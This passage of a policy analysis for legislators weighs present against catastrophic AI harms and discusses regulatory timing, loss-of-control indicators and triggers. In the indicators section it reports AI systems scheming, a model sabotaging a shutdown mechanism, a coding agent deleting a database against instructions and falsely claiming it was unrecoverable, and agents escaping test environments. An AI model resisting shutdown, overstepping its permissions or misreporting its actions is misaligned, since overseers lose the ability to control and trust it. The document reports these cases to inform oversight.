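People often use the rule more loosely, scoring each part out of five and adding the scores. A problem that nobody can do anything about could then score 5 for scale, 5 for neglectedness and 1 for tractability, and rank above one that scores 3 for each. Multiplying the scores reduces this error, provided that a hopeless problem can score zero for tractability.

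Neglect can also be misleading. When a problem is neglected, the cheapest useful measures are usually still available, as is probably true of AI safety, but sometimes others have looked at the problem and found nothing worth funding. Before favouring a proposal because its problem is neglected, a committee should ask why nobody else is funding it. The committee can then use the three questions to cut twenty proposals to about five, and ask officials for the full calculation on those.

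## The dispute over long-term and present harms from AI

A committee that has ranked its AI proposals by cost and benefit may still hear that they don't belong on the same list. Suppose one proposal would fund tests of whether AI agents can escape their developers' control, and another would fund inspectors to check whether recruitment software rejects disabled applicants. Some witnesses will say that even discussing the first makes the second less likely to happen. The committee needs to know how good the evidence for this "distraction argument" is before dividing its time and money.

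### Who thinks what

The dispute became prominent in 2023. That May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The journal *Nature* soon published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*. Critics of extinction talk worry about discrimination, fraud, surveillance, sexual deepfakes and harm to children. Many also think the talk suits AI companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and points regulators towards systems that don't exist yet.

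Some critics question whose fears determine which AI risks get attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' fear of extinction can hide suffering elsewhere, citing disinformation campaigns in Kenya, which began before today's chatbots existed.

In 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought the British government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should do more about near-term security and social risks, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe, and it was concerned that nobody had indicators to warn of one.

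People who would prioritize extreme risks reply that present harms already have advocates, including victims, charities and regulators. A government can compensate the victims of a biased program and have the program fixed, but it can't repair an irreversible loss. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, applies the basic risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

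The point about advocates is weaker for AI than for many other present harms. Victims of online fraud know that they have lost money, but someone rejected by recruitment software may not know that software was involved. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of British MPs and peers, concludes that people are often unaware of AI that affects their rights. Some present harms are also irreversible for the person who suffers them, though society can usually learn from them in time to protect others.

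A third group thinks the division is a mistake. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the two sets of problems are connected, partly because the institutions that governments build for today's AI will shape how they handle later systems. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher separate the assessment of a particular risk from the politics of risk. On this view, if a company benefits from a warning, that is a good reason to check the warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Sætra and Danaher worry that if the two sides keep fighting, governments may manage neither kind of risk.

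Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out in 2020 that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up when a capability will arrive, when its effects will appear, how certain they are and how extreme they could be. Loss of control is an extreme risk and its worst form is uncertain, but AI agents attacked real people's software in July 2026, so it is hard to call the whole subject long-term.

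### Small harms that add up

Present harms could also lead to a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe. In the decisive one, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a very capable AI system, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the accumulative one, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

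Voice cloning might become so cheap that people stop trusting calls and videos, including genuine ones from officials. Hospitals might also come to depend on a single AI supplier. Neither change would be a catastrophe by itself, but in a severe pandemic, people might ignore official instructions in the same week that the hospitals' software failed. Such a combined failure differs from the gradual transfer of decisions to AI, which could leave people without influence even without a collapse.

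*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's AI can worsen existential risks from other sources. For example, a flood of false reports could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous.

Kasirzadeh's argument gives a committee a useful reason to examine how present harms interact, which separate regulators for privacy, broadcasting and equality may easily miss. Its weakness is that almost any harm could qualify. Kasirzadeh does not say how a government would set the threshold at which accumulated damage becomes critical, and societies repair damage as it happens. A witness who claims that present harms are building towards that threshold should have to meet the same causal-path test as a witness on mirror life.

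The size of the contribution also matters. In the earlier invented example, the catastrophe programme saved 6,800 lives on average and the present-harm programme saved 2,500. To match it, the present-harm programme would also have to cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to about 0.937% as a side effect, which is nearly two-thirds of the reduction the catastrophe programme achieves. Accumulative risk can therefore change the ranking of two programmes with similar benefits, but it would take a very large side effect to change the ranking when one is clearly ahead.

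### Does talk of catastrophe distract the public?

The distraction argument is a claim about cause and effect, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes it on that basis. In one version of the argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper argues that ChatGPT is at least as likely to have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the fear did bring in money, it wouldn't follow that anyone cared less about discrimination. The paper does accept that executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation.

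The best direct test of whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

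The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average ratings, compared with the control group. Capability is rated from 1 to 5, and likelihood and impact are rated from 1 to 10. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Study | Participants | Capability for existential harm | Capability for immediate harm | Likelihood of immediate harm | Impact of immediate harm |
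|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 in the US | +0.28* | +0.18* | – | – |
| 2 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | – | – | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 4,800 in the US | +0.25* | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people take extinction more seriously without consistently making them care less about anything else. In the first study, it also made them think AI was more capable of immediate harm. Only one result supports the distraction argument, the fall of 0.42 in the second study. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the correction, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. Every group in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

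*worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about the study, goes too far in treating it as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. Even if people can worry more about every risk at once, a committee with 30 sessions a year can't hold more hearings on all of them. The participants were members of an online panel who read a few headlines on one occasion, whereas a minister may hear the same message from lobbyists for years. The experiments also didn't measure how legislators divide their time or where governments send money and skilled staff.

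Later work hasn't filled this gap. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still describes the distraction claim as contested and lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the open questions. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's finding with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

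A later message test suggests that talk of extinction doesn't move people very much, which is a different reason to doubt that it crowds out other concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages described nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily picture themselves in an extinction scenario. Campaigners who want action on extreme risks therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

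### Does it distract governments?

There is less evidence on governments, and it is mixed. Britain gave its new taskforce on advanced AI, the forerunner of AISI, an initial £100 million in 2023. The following year it announced £10 million to help existing regulators build their AI expertise. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities related to AI. Computer Weekly reported that the chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission told a parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that a lack of resources was the greatest hurdle.

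The tenfold difference shows what ministers wanted to start in those two years, but not that regulators would have received the £100 million if nobody had mentioned extinction. Regulators also already had their own budgets, while the taskforce was starting from nothing.

There is better evidence of distraction in the government's plans for legislation. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that ministers had described the scope of their promised AI bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to do little about systems already in use. If a bill with that scope had become law, its focus on future systems would have narrowed the protection against current ones.

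But the bill had not become law, and Parliament has done more about some present harms than about extreme risks. In 2025 it passed a law against creating sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. In November 2026 the country still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most capable models, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out.

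Ministers may be neglecting discrimination by AI more because they are focused on economic growth than because of talk about extinction. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the government had concentrated on the benefits of AI for growth, though it had also taken important steps on some risks, especially those to national security. The same witness complained that the government's AI plan had ambitious targets for adoption but little on reducing risks and nothing on human rights.

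A legislature could test the distraction argument on its own work with little effort. Clerks could record how many hearing hours, how many staff days and how much research money went to each kind of harm in the two years before and the two years after extreme risks joined the agenda. If the hours on present AI harms fell while total hours on AI stayed the same, the argument would have some support.

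### What people worry about, and over what period

Rankings also change with the period people consider. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 experts and leaders rated the severity of 33 risks over two years and over ten. They ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th over two years and fifth over ten. Conflict between states through trade and sanctions ranked first over two years but fell out of the top ten over the longer period, while extreme weather rose from fourth to first.

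A committee that asked only about the next two years would have put AI near the bottom of its agenda. Respondents answered before the incidents of July 2026, so AI might rank higher over two years today. The AI category covers all kinds of harm from AI, so its rank does not measure fear of extinction. The survey lists misinformation separately, in second place over two years and fourth over ten. A committee should ask its witnesses to rank harms over both periods, and look most closely at those whose rank changes most.

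The public seems to worry about both present and long-term harms from AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider immediate harms more likely, because someone can be concerned about an outcome they think is fairly unlikely.

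The polls give reason to doubt that voters would punish a legislature for spending time on extreme risks. They help little in deciding how to divide a budget, because none of these questions covered what people would give up.

### Two committees with overlapping remedies

In autumn 2026, two British parliamentary committees published reports on AI that started from opposite sides of the dispute. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which reported on 14 September after ten evidence sessions, began with the rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy, and with people AI was already affecting. It had heard about software that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and about systems that flagged workers for discipline without good reason. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which reported on 18 November, began with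 the most capable models, including AI agents that had broken out of test environments.

The table sets out their main proposals. Details of the joint committee's report come from Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* and *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Details of the business committee's report come from the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

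| Subject | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Business Committee | Do they coincide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | An AI bill covering all sectors | An AI safety and security bill | Yes, on the need for a law |
| Regulator | A single independent body set up by statute | A statutory regulator separate from AISI | Yes |
| Access to models | Developers must submit powerful new models to AISI | Evaluators get a legal right of access | Yes |
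| Before release | Prior approval where the risk to human rights is high | Independent scrutiny of safety assessments for high-risk systems | Largely |
| Power to stop | The regulator can block or withdraw a system | The regulator can also pause training and testing | Largely |
| Incidents | A public record of incidents | Compulsory reports of incidents and near misses | Largely |
| Redress | The regulator can order remedies in individual cases | Clearer liability and routes to redress | Yes |
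| Systems that might evade control | A ban on developing them | Ministers set limits and the regulator enforces them | No |

The last row is surprising because the committee that started from present rights made the more drastic proposal about future systems, though it wanted a public consultation on the details of all its bans. It had taken evidence from campaigners, regulators and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for his work on superintelligence. The business committee wanted a framework of digital rights. Neither committee seems to have thought that concern for one kind of harm meant neglecting the other.

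Both committees also thought the law should place more responsibility on the companies that develop AI. British law now applies mainly when someone uses a system, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. An employer may therefore be liable for a biased recruitment program that it didn't design and can't inspect. For the same reason, nobody has a clear legal duty to prevent a dangerous model from being built.

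This agreement is encouraging, but the two committees' conclusions aren't independent, because they work in the same Parliament and the summer's incidents influenced both. They also agree more about legal powers than about priorities. A new regulator with fifty inspectors would still have to decide how many to send to employers and how many to AI laboratories.

### A way to divide time and money

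A committee can avoid much of the dispute by first funding measures that help with both kinds of harm. Mandatory incident reporting could reveal both a chatbot that gave a child dangerous advice and an agent that left its test network. A legal right to examine models would let one team test them for racial bias and another test whether they would attack other computers. Whistleblower protection would cover employees worried about either kind of harm.

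Ranking present harms and extreme risks separately tends to undervalue measures that reduce both. Suppose a reporting system costs £12 million a year and provides £8 million in benefits by reducing present harms and £6 million by reducing extreme risks. Officials who count only one of these benefits will reject it, although the total of £14 million exceeds the cost.

Witnesses will soon learn to describe every proposal as reducing both present and long-term harms, so the committee should ask for a separate estimate of each benefit. A proposal that addresses almost entirely one kind of harm should compete with others of that kind. Classifying proposals this way is better than classifying risks, because a risk such as the gradual transfer of decisions to AI involves both kinds of harm.

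Some important measures address only extreme risks or only present harms. A facility for studying how to contain an AI agent, for example, does little for someone wrongly refused a loan. After funding the measures that serve both purposes, the committee should reserve a fixed share of the remaining money for extreme risks and spend the rest on present harms. If it has £100 million and spends £40 million on shared measures, a reserve of one-fifth would give £12 million to extreme risks and £48 million to present harms. Officials would rank the proposals within each share by cost and benefit. The same rule works for hearings, and would reserve six of 30 sessions for extreme risks.

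Economists will object that fixed shares waste money, and that the committee should move money to whichever side it does more good. In the earlier example, if smaller sums saved proportionally fewer lives, moving £100 million from the present-harm programme to the catastrophe programme would save 340 lives instead of 125. Under a rule that prevented the move, 215 fewer lives would be saved.

That is a serious objection if the figures are right. If the chance of catastrophe is ten times lower, the same £100 million would save only 34 lives, and moving it would lose 91. Nobody can measure which figure is correct, and a new estimate could reverse the ranking every year. Research teams can't do much useful work if they have to close whenever a forecast changes. A fixed share wastes some money but protects against a large mistake in either direction. The committee could reduce the waste by reserving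 one-fifth for extreme risks and half for present harms, and letting all other proposals compete for the rest.

No formula gives the right share, and one-fifth is only an illustration, but a committee that publishes its figure lets other people challenge it.

Protected money can also attract weak projects, and officials may relabel old ones to qualify. The committee should still require each project to pass a break-even test and carry unspent money forward for a year or two before releasing it. Ministers may treat the reserve as a maximum and refuse to spend more, which would be a particular problem after a serious incident. The rule should define the share as a minimum and set a date for reviewing it.

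Critics of extinction talk may see a reserve as a permanent form of the distraction they feared. They would be right that, with a fixed budget, the £12 million could have helped people who are suffering now. But the reserve also protects the other £48 million, which a single ranking by expected loss could direct mostly to risks with a tiny chance of enormous harm.

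## Deciding when to act on a risk that has not materialised

A committee that has set aside time and money for extreme risks must still decide when to ask for a law. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University, explained why there is rarely a good time to act. While a technology is new, a government can change its course cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify the change. By the time the harms are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

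In a debate published by Westminster Brief, an MP who had worked for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, said that governments had held back from regulating the early internet to encourage innovation. Large companies then took over much of it, and the MP thought the result was less varied and less safe than people might want. But legislators in 1995 could hardly have foreseen social media, and rules written then might well have dealt with the wrong problems.

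### The value of waiting

Waiting gives a legislature better information and engineers time to find cheaper remedies. It also avoids restricting a technology that turns out to be harmless. A minister applied the argument about information to AI in a Lords debate of January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). The minister warned that without a shared scientific understanding, the government might do too little about real threats or too much at the expense of innovation.

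To see when this argument works, suppose there is a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous. A restriction would cost £3 billion and prevent all the harm. A study will show in two years whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, there is a 25% chance that the harm happens before the study ends. Otherwise, it happens later unless the government restricts the technology. The table shows the average cost of each choice.

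| Size of the harm | Restrict now | Wait for the study | Never restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 billion | £3 billion | £0.95 billion | £2 billion |
| £100 billion | £3 billion | £5.45 billion | £20 billion |

Waiting is the cheapest option until the harm reaches £51 billion, when restricting now becomes cheaper. The harm from extreme risks is usually well above any such threshold, and some of it is irreversible, so no later remedy would make up for the delay. Restrictions can also be hard to reverse, because firms that have adapted to a rule often lobby to keep it.

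The example also assumes that the government can act on the day the study ends, which no legislature can do.

### Warning time and response time

A committee can wait for a clear sign of danger if the warning time is longer than the response time. Warning time is the gap between that sign and the point at which nobody can prevent the harm. Response time is how long a government takes to confirm the sign, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. If the response time is longer, the committee has to act before the sign appears, on whatever evidence it has.

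Suppose officials need six months to confirm a warning sign, a committee needs 14 months for an inquiry, Parliament needs a year to pass a bill, and a new regulator needs another year to start work. The whole response takes 44 months. For mirror life, the warning sign might be a laboratory building a working mirror ribosome. If a mirror bacterium would follow five years after that sign, the regulator would start work 16 months before the bacterium existed, but if it would follow in two years, the regulator would start 20 months too late.

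Parliament could, however, hold the inquiry and pass the bill before the sign appears, leaving the regulator's powers dormant until they are needed. The response time would then fall to 18 months, so a two-year warning would be enough. This eases Collingridge's problem, because the legislature prepares early but restricts nobody until it knows more.

Estimates of warning time will be rough, so a committee should plan for the short end of the range. It should also ask whether there would be any warning at all, since a state that learned to break other countries' codes, for example, would keep quiet about it.

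### Quantum-resistant encryption

Governments have followed this rule most fully with encryption. Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody was close to building one, but the US standards agency, NIST, began looking for replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024.

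They started so early because encrypted data can be stolen long before anyone can read it. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to change the encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone can break it, there is a problem whenever

x + y > z

Suppose a quantum computer that can break today's encryption arrives in 2040, and an intelligence file must stay secret for 15 years. Any such file sent under the old encryption after 2025 is at risk if somebody has collected it. If changing to new encryption takes nine years, the work should have started in 2016 to finish by 2025.

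The US government had planned to finish the changeover in 2035. An executive order in 2026 brought the deadline for federal systems forward to 2030, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, and new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. In the example, the earlier deadline cuts the time agencies keep sending vulnerable files from ten years to five.

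Discoveries made with AI then raised some doubt about the new standards and made the planned changeover more urgent. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an attack, found by an unreleased Claude model, on the mathematics behind two of the standards. The attack would need a quantum computer and does not break either standard, though Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run. Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up the changeover immediately. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that AI companies had warned the agency privately. The NSA said the companies' discoveries affected encryption that businesses and government agencies use now.

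In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US bodies said that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption (CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). They acted anyway because the NSA believes that adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt later. Standards and deadlines were already in place, so officials could tell people to go faster. If governments had waited until 2026 to begin, officials would have had no remedy to recommend.

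By acting early, governments risked choosing the wrong replacement. Researchers expect the new attack to improve. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats the ability to swap one method for another as the real measure of readiness. Collingridge gave similar advice in 1980, urging governments to prefer decisions they could correct cheaply. Stopping the changeover would be worse, because the older methods take far fewer quantum resources to break.

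Timing also affects the cost. A purchasing rule is cheap if it starts before the next round of orders. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA asked buyers to put the new post-quantum requirements into their contracts because some equipment is difficult or impossible to update after purchase.

Encryption is a favourable case for acting early. Shor had shown how a large quantum computer could break existing methods, engineers could test the replacements, and the new methods will still protect data if no such computer ever appears. Nobody has a tested remedy for an AI model that escapes control, so a committee has to rely much more on spotting the danger in time.

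### Indicators of loss of control

Intelligence agencies have faced this problem since the Cold War. They listed what an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving troops, and watched for those actions. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) applied this method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They distinguish an indicator, a behaviour to watch for, from an indication, evidence that the behaviour has happened.

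Their seven indicators are:

- Scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate.
- Manipulation of people, especially vulnerable ones, or of other AI systems.
- Deception.
- Self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown.
- Acquiring computers, data or permissions without authorisation.
- Goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that only looks right in training. In one experiment, a program trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level ignored the coin when researchers moved it, and ran to the right-hand end anyway.
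- Drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour after release.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found at least one documented case of each. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies or from outside researchers working with them, but some is more independent. Palisade Research, a non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early trials. Clearer instructions reduced this behaviour in later tests but did not eliminate it in every model. There is less evidence from ordinary use, and it depends on someone reporting what went wrong. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data.

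The cases vary in how much they reveal about control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count the security flaws found in about 12% of 7,700 AI-written files as goal misgeneralisation, but human programmers write insecure code too. If ordinary bugs count as indications, a committee will get so many warnings that it stops reading them.

The report sorts the evidence into six warning levels but does not tie any of them to a specific action. The last column of the table suggests actions a legislature might tie to them.

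| Level | Evidence | Possible action, fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere | A yearly hearing |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests | Money for independent teams to repeat the tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several studies finding the same behaviour | Compulsory incident reports within days |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across different uses, or two indicators in one system | Inspection of the developer and an emergency hearing |
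| 4 | Widespread incidents, three indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm | Suspension of the affected systems and a pause in related training |
| 5 | Controls have failed and harm is spreading widely | Emergency powers to disconnect systems |

### How triggers fail

A trigger is useful only if people can agree on whether it has been met. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret the deleted database as a case of deception, self-preservation and scheming. Those three indicators, along with the concealment and harm involved, meet most of the description of Level 4, but the incident was isolated, which fits Level 2. The report doesn't explain whether a case must meet every condition, and it takes no position on the current level. Before a legislature adopts a trigger, it could ask two teams of officials to score the same ten incidents separately. If the teams often disagree, the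 wording needs more work.

A trigger can also be based on the wrong measure. In June 2009 the World Health Organization declared an influenza pandemic under a definition based on how widely the virus had spread, regardless of its severity. The declaration activated vaccine contracts held by several European governments, which bought millions of doses for what proved to be a fairly mild disease. A similar mistake for AI might be a trigger based on test scores, since models that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may behave better during tests.

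Governments sometimes ignore a trigger that works. The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency, its highest alarm at the time, on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little until March. The declaration's recommendations were not binding, so a legislature that wants its own trigger to lead to action should specify in law what must be done and who must do it.

Models can also pass a trigger between checks. Suppose a committee sets a trigger at a time horizon of 40 hours when the best models are at 27, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR found. Models would pass the trigger in about two months. If the committee checked once a year, it would discover this ten months late, when the horizon was about 270 hours.

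More frequent checks help, but the trigger also has to allow for growth during the response. If the response takes *R* months and the measure doubles every *D* months, then

trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^(R/D)

If the doubling time is 3.6 months and the response takes nine months, the trigger should be less than a fifth of the dangerous level. If the response is a new law that takes two years, the trigger should be about a hundredth of that level. Models would reach such a low trigger long before there was much evidence of danger, and a government would struggle to justify acting so early. A legislature that wants to use triggers for AI therefore needs to create the legal powers in advance.

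### Britain: a law now, or principles first

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. It identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, which fall into four groups.

- Limits: no definitions of acceptable harm or thresholds for risk.
- Information: no legal right to examine models, no independent check on developers' safety claims, no required safety evidence before release, no compulsory incident reports, and too little protection for whistleblowers.
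- Intervention: weak controls on training, internal use and containment, no power to halt an unsafe system, and too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
- Redress: unclear liability and poor routes to a remedy.

The MPs want ministers to set the limits, using technical evidence from AISI, because ministers answer to Parliament. The new regulator would enforce the limits, if necessary by pausing training or blocking a release. According to SCL, the MPs also want a significant change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use to trigger a new assessment.

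At present, AI companies set their own limits. An OpenAI executive told MPs that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" (LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). That decision is evidence that a company's own trigger can work, even when a product is nearly ready. But OpenAI chose the test, the threshold and the response, and a rival with a lower threshold could have released a similar model.

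If the law leaves ministers to set the limits, they may never set any. The law could include provisional limits that apply until ministers replace them.

The British government is prioritising international principles on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham aims to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027, which would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that there is no timetable for a British AI law, though Burnham accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit. The government has also rejected a "kill switch" for AI emergencies, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

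On 6 December, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the best argument for this order of events. Companies in the United States and China build the most advanced models. If Britain made testing compulsory, they might stop giving it access, and rules with "no one to regulate" would be as bad as no rules (Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). AISI's knowledge does depend on that access, and a British regulator would find it very hard to pause training in California.

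The argument is weaker for measures that place a lighter burden on foreign developers. A company that sells AI to British hospitals probably would not leave the market because it had to report serious incidents. The government is already pursuing a similar duty through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

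Waiting for the compact also lengthens the response time. At METR's rate, AI's time horizon would grow about tenfold in the year before the summit, and Parliament would not start on a bill until the summit was held. The MPs said that seeking international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. One compromise would be to draft the bill now, bring the reporting duties into force at once and hold back the power to pause training until other countries agree to something similar.

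### What 24 experts thought would work

A RAND study gives some reason to doubt the stricter measures. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants can revise their views over several rounds.

The experts were not optimistic about most of the measures, and over three rounds they became more sceptical that most were feasible. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. The Business Committee's plan relies heavily on the kinds of measures the panel rated lowest.

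That doesn't refute the plan. The panel was small, considered the United States, and met in January and February 2025, well before AI agents attacked outside organisations. The experts also assessed whether a measure was feasible as well as desirable, so a low rating may partly reflect their view of Congress, since they thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

It still makes sense to start with the panel's preferred options, because they would improve the indicators. RAND suggests structured disclosure programmes and "safe harbours", which protect researchers from legal action when they test systems in good faith. Such protection may not be enough when a company controls the evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business Committee, told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of what an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to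 keep AI safe (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

### The United States acts without a new law

The US government intervened about sixteen months after the panel met, without any new statute. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026, describes the intervention. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies can supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

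An executive order that month had set up a voluntary scheme for the government to see leading models up to 30 days before release, and had stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the government now runs a licensing system in practice.

The American response was far faster than anything a new British regulator could manage within three years. It shows that a government with a broad existing power can remove a model from the market when it wants to. But the administration had published no threshold that outsiders could plan around. According to The Information, it was still refusing in early November to release information about the voluntary scheme. So other companies can't tell what would lead to a withdrawal, and legislators can't judge whether the June decision was justified.

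The action also depended on officials' attitudes. In September President Trump dismissed the need for guardrails, writing that AI needed only a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press. A power that officials can use in a day but have no duty to use is a poor trigger. A law written for this purpose could keep the speed while setting a threshold for action, requiring written reasons and providing a right of appeal.

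### The objections to acting early

Companies object that early rules may be expensive and aimed at the wrong risks. A developer that paused training could lose its lead over a rival in another country, even if the alarm turned out to be false. Expensive testing may also help the largest firms. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* makes this point about OpenAI, which now supports mandatory safety rules for the biggest developers and could afford to comply. Applying the rules only above a high level of capability would spare most small firms, though a small firm that reached that level would still face the full cost.

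The industry is divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed laws that include independent evaluation and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Jaan Tallinn, who helped found Cambridge's centre on existential risk, wants a moratorium on further training, which suggests he thinks the warning time has already run out.

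Civil-liberties objections concern how a government might use the powers. To enforce a limit on training, officials would need to know who is using large amounts of computing power and for what. A bill introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban superintelligent AI and let the government monitor and restrict its "precursors". That term could cover much ordinary research unless the law defined it narrowly.

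In the 1990s the US government applied weapons export controls to encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish his own code, sued, and a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the Constitution. Someone who publishes the weights of an AI model could make a similar argument, although weights are much harder for a person to read than code. The export controls were meant to protect national security, but they also made ordinary users less safe by leaving many people with weaker encryption.

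These are good reasons to limit emergency powers, but they don't justify having none, since the American case suggests that a government in a hurry will use whatever law it already has. A pause could lapse after 60 days unless the regulator persuaded a court that the danger remained. Whenever the regulator used the power, the law could require it to tell the committee within a day and to publish its reasons, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

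## Keeping attention on a risk across elections

A trigger written into law is useless if nobody is watching the indicator when it reaches the threshold. In 2006, after a bird flu scare, California spent more than $200 million on measures that included three mobile hospitals and a stockpile of masks and ventilators. Five years later a new governor inherited a huge deficit and stopped paying to store and maintain them, which saved at most $5.8 million a year. The state gave much of the equipment away and was short of ventilators when Covid-19 arrived in 2020.

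Pandemics were no less likely in 2011 than before, but the officials who had worried about them had moved on, and their successors had more pressing problems. Any risk on a committee's watch list could lose attention in the same way.

### What voters reward

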